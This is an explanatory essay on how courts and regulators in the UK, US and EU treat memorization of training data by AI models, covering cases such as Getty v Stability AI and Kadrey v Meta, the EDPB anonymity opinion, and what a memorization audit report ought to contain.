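Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in the UK over Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reported in *Press Gazette* that Getty withdrew a key part of the case during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in the UK. Getty still claimed that the model was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the UK.

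The High Court rejected this on November 4, 2025. It held that an infringing copy must be a copy, and that Stable Diffusion does not store or reproduce Getty's works. Getty had not contested the second point, which limits what the ruling shows about memorization. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* explains that Getty did not claim the model was or contained a copy of its pictures. Getty argued that the law did not require the model to be or contain a copy, because making it had involved copying the pictures.

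The judge therefore did not have to weigh extracted photographs against controls. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* gives good evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorized some pictures, but it doesn't show that any of them were Getty's. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the ruling is compatible with a model producing nearly identical copies of training pictures, since the weights only determine how the program responds to a prompt. By that reasoning, even extracting Getty's own pictures might not have helped its case.

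Getty won a narrow trade mark claim over outputs that showed its watermarks. In image audits, a watermark counts as a template because it appears on many different photographs. Its presence in an output strongly suggests that the training set contained watermarked pictures, but not that the model copied any particular one.

The copyright ruling isn't final either. The High Court gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Getty still argues that an infringing copy need not contain a copy of the work, so it could win the appeal without the court deciding what Stable Diffusion memorized.

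### Failed and successful extraction in US courts

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a failed attempt to extract training text helped the developer. Thirteen authors sued Meta for training Llama on their books, and Meta claimed fair use, the US rule that permits some unlicensed copying. One way to defeat that defense was to show that readers could get the books from Llama instead of buying them. But even prompts designed to extract training text had produced no more than 50 words from any of the authors' books. In June 2025 the judge rejected the argument that Llama could substitute for the books in this way and ruled for Meta on the training claim, while stressing that the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market.

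That decision is consistent with later findings that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly a third of an essay collection by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs. The judge wanted to know whether Llama could replace the books for readers, and most of the memorized text would be very hard to extract by sampling. If the question had been what the weights encode, the 50-word figure would have been a poor measure.

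The *New York Times* had more success. Its complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft included long passages of its articles that it had obtained from GPT-4. OpenAI replied in a court filing that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts to get them. In 2025, a judge refused to dismiss the claim that the outputs were substantially similar to the articles, which let the claim proceed but did not decide it. The broader dispute over fair use was continuing in November 2026, when music companies filed arguments in it (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry intervenes in Open AI’s big legal battle with newspapers*).

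### Text that a chatbot looked up

A chatbot can also copy an article it has just found on the web. The first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, involves this kind of copying. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, complains that Google's Gemini chatbot reproduced its news articles and that Google trained on them. The court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), explains that Gemini retrieves current pages while composing its answers.

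On November 3, 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the court, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. In case the judges answer anyway, he also writes in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that training a language model involves reproducing the works. His opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

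An auditor who wants to show memorization should turn off web search or record every page the chatbot retrieves. Otherwise, even a perfect match with a news article isn't evidence that the model stored the article in its weights, because the chatbot could have copied it from the web.

### When is a model a copy?

No US court has yet decided whether a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it. If it is, anyone who downloads the weights makes another copy, even if no user ever asks for the text. The developer could still argue fair use.

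US law defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed, and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with a machine. The US Copyright Office has concluded that whatever a model's weights contain is fixed in this sense. Lemley and Cooper object that it cited no case for this, and that existing law offers little help with an object that might or might not produce the work. They expect courts to look at what the model does in practice and to find a copy only where it is "straightforward to extract" the work. They call this result unsatisfying as policy, but the most likely one under current law. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases, but had no clients as of July 2026.)

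Cooper and Grimmelmann take a broader view, arguing that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it because the work is in the weights whether or not anyone extracts it. Lemley and Cooper also say that memorized data remains in a model even if nobody can extract it. Cooper co-wrote both papers, and the papers give the same technical account but differ on how the law will treat memorized data.

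The same audit can therefore lead to different conclusions:

| Audit result | If ease of extraction decides | If memorization decides |
|---|---|---|
| A short opening produces nearly the whole book every time | Copy | Copy |
| A passage appears once in 1,000 attempts, and comparable unseen passages never appear | Doubtful | Copy of that passage |
| A passage is far more probable than any control, but would take trillions of attempts | No copy | Copy of that passage |
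| A passage appears often, but so do comparable unseen passages | No evidence of copying | No evidence of copying |

Under Lemley and Cooper's test, the number of attempts needed to extract the text can decide the case, but nobody has said how many still count as straightforward. It seems reasonable to set the limit low, at least for whole works, because the person extracting the text must also recognize the right output among hundreds of wrong ones, which is hard without already owning the book. But the rule for matching outputs to the original shouldn't be too strict, because copyright law doesn't require an infringing copy to be identical.

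Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's view, the number of attempts affects only the chance of finding the evidence. The comparison with controls matters most, since it separates memorized text from text that any good model could guess. But a model that has memorized only a novel's copyright notice is hardly a copy of the novel, and a p-value doesn't show how much memorized text is enough to make it one.

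The Munich rulings come close to Cooper and Grimmelmann's view because the court treated memorization itself as reproduction. But GEMA's simple prompts would probably have satisfied Lemley and Cooper's test too. The rulings don't make clear how the court would treat a lyric that a model produced once in 10,000 attempts.

### When a model counts as anonymous

Privacy regulators have to consider much rarer outputs. EU data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a developer may want to claim that its model is anonymous even though it trained on personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, rejects the idea that this is true of every model. The developer has to show that two things are both very unlikely:

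- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

The assessment must consider every means that the developer or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have access, is reasonably likely to use. Testing with ordinary requests is therefore not enough. For a model with public weights, an auditor should also compute probabilities directly and try fine-tuning.

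The board says the likelihood must be "insignificant" but gives no number. If an auditor finds no personal data in 10,000 independent outputs, the true leak rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, which still allows for up to about 300 leaks per million outputs. Even a much lower rate might be significant for someone whose medical history is easy to extract with the right prompt.

The opinion also lists the kinds of attack that tests should cover, including membership inference and extraction of training text. A model that passes a search for copies could still reveal that a hospital patient's records were in the training set, and the patient might object to that alone. The developer also has to document its tests and safeguards. If a regulator can't confirm the claim from those documents, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty to show compliance. France's privacy regulator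 published guidance on how to carry out this analysis in July 2025.

### What the EU code of practice requires

The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) helps developers comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its copyright chapter promise to use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training content. They also promise to prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service or, for open-source models, to note the prohibition in the documentation.

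These commitments concern outputs, so a filter that reliably blocks copies could satisfy them even if the weights still encode every work. The privacy opinion is stricter because it also covers extraction from the model itself. The code doesn't specify a test, a number of attempts or an acceptable rate of copying, so a developer could run a few hundred ordinary prompts, find nothing and describe its safeguards as effective.

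### What an audit report should contain

A judge or regulator usually can't repeat an audit, so they have to rely on the report. The table shows what the report should include, using an invented audit of 200 poems as an example.

| Item | Example entry | What it lets an outsider check |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the training set | Second release of the pretraining data; fine-tuning data not searched | Whether the poems were members, and what the search left out |
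| Model and prompts | Dated model version; first 50 tokens of each poem; web search off | Whether the prompt or a web page supplied the text |
| Number of attempts | 1,000 outputs per poem | How easy the text is to extract |
| Match rule | Next 50 tokens, with at most five edits | Whether the matches are close enough to matter |
| Controls | 999 poems published after training, tested in the same way | Whether the model could have guessed the text |
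| Error rate | 0.1% per poem, so about 0.2 false matches expected in 200 | How far to trust the list of matches |
| Tests that found nothing | 186 of the 200 poems; two earlier sets of prompts | Whether the auditor reported only the successes |

The auditor should attach the complete outputs, including the failures, and any system prompt. For an open-weight model, the auditor should also report the hardware and numerical precision, since small numerical differences can prevent an exact match.

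People who commission audits are often tempted to leave out the tests that found nothing. If an author's lawyer runs 20 independent tests on a book the model wasn't trained on, and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 64% chance of at least one positive result. A report that mentions only that result will look like solid evidence. A developer can also mislead by reporting that a search found no copies without saying what the search could detect, so the report should include the results of a test with planted copies.
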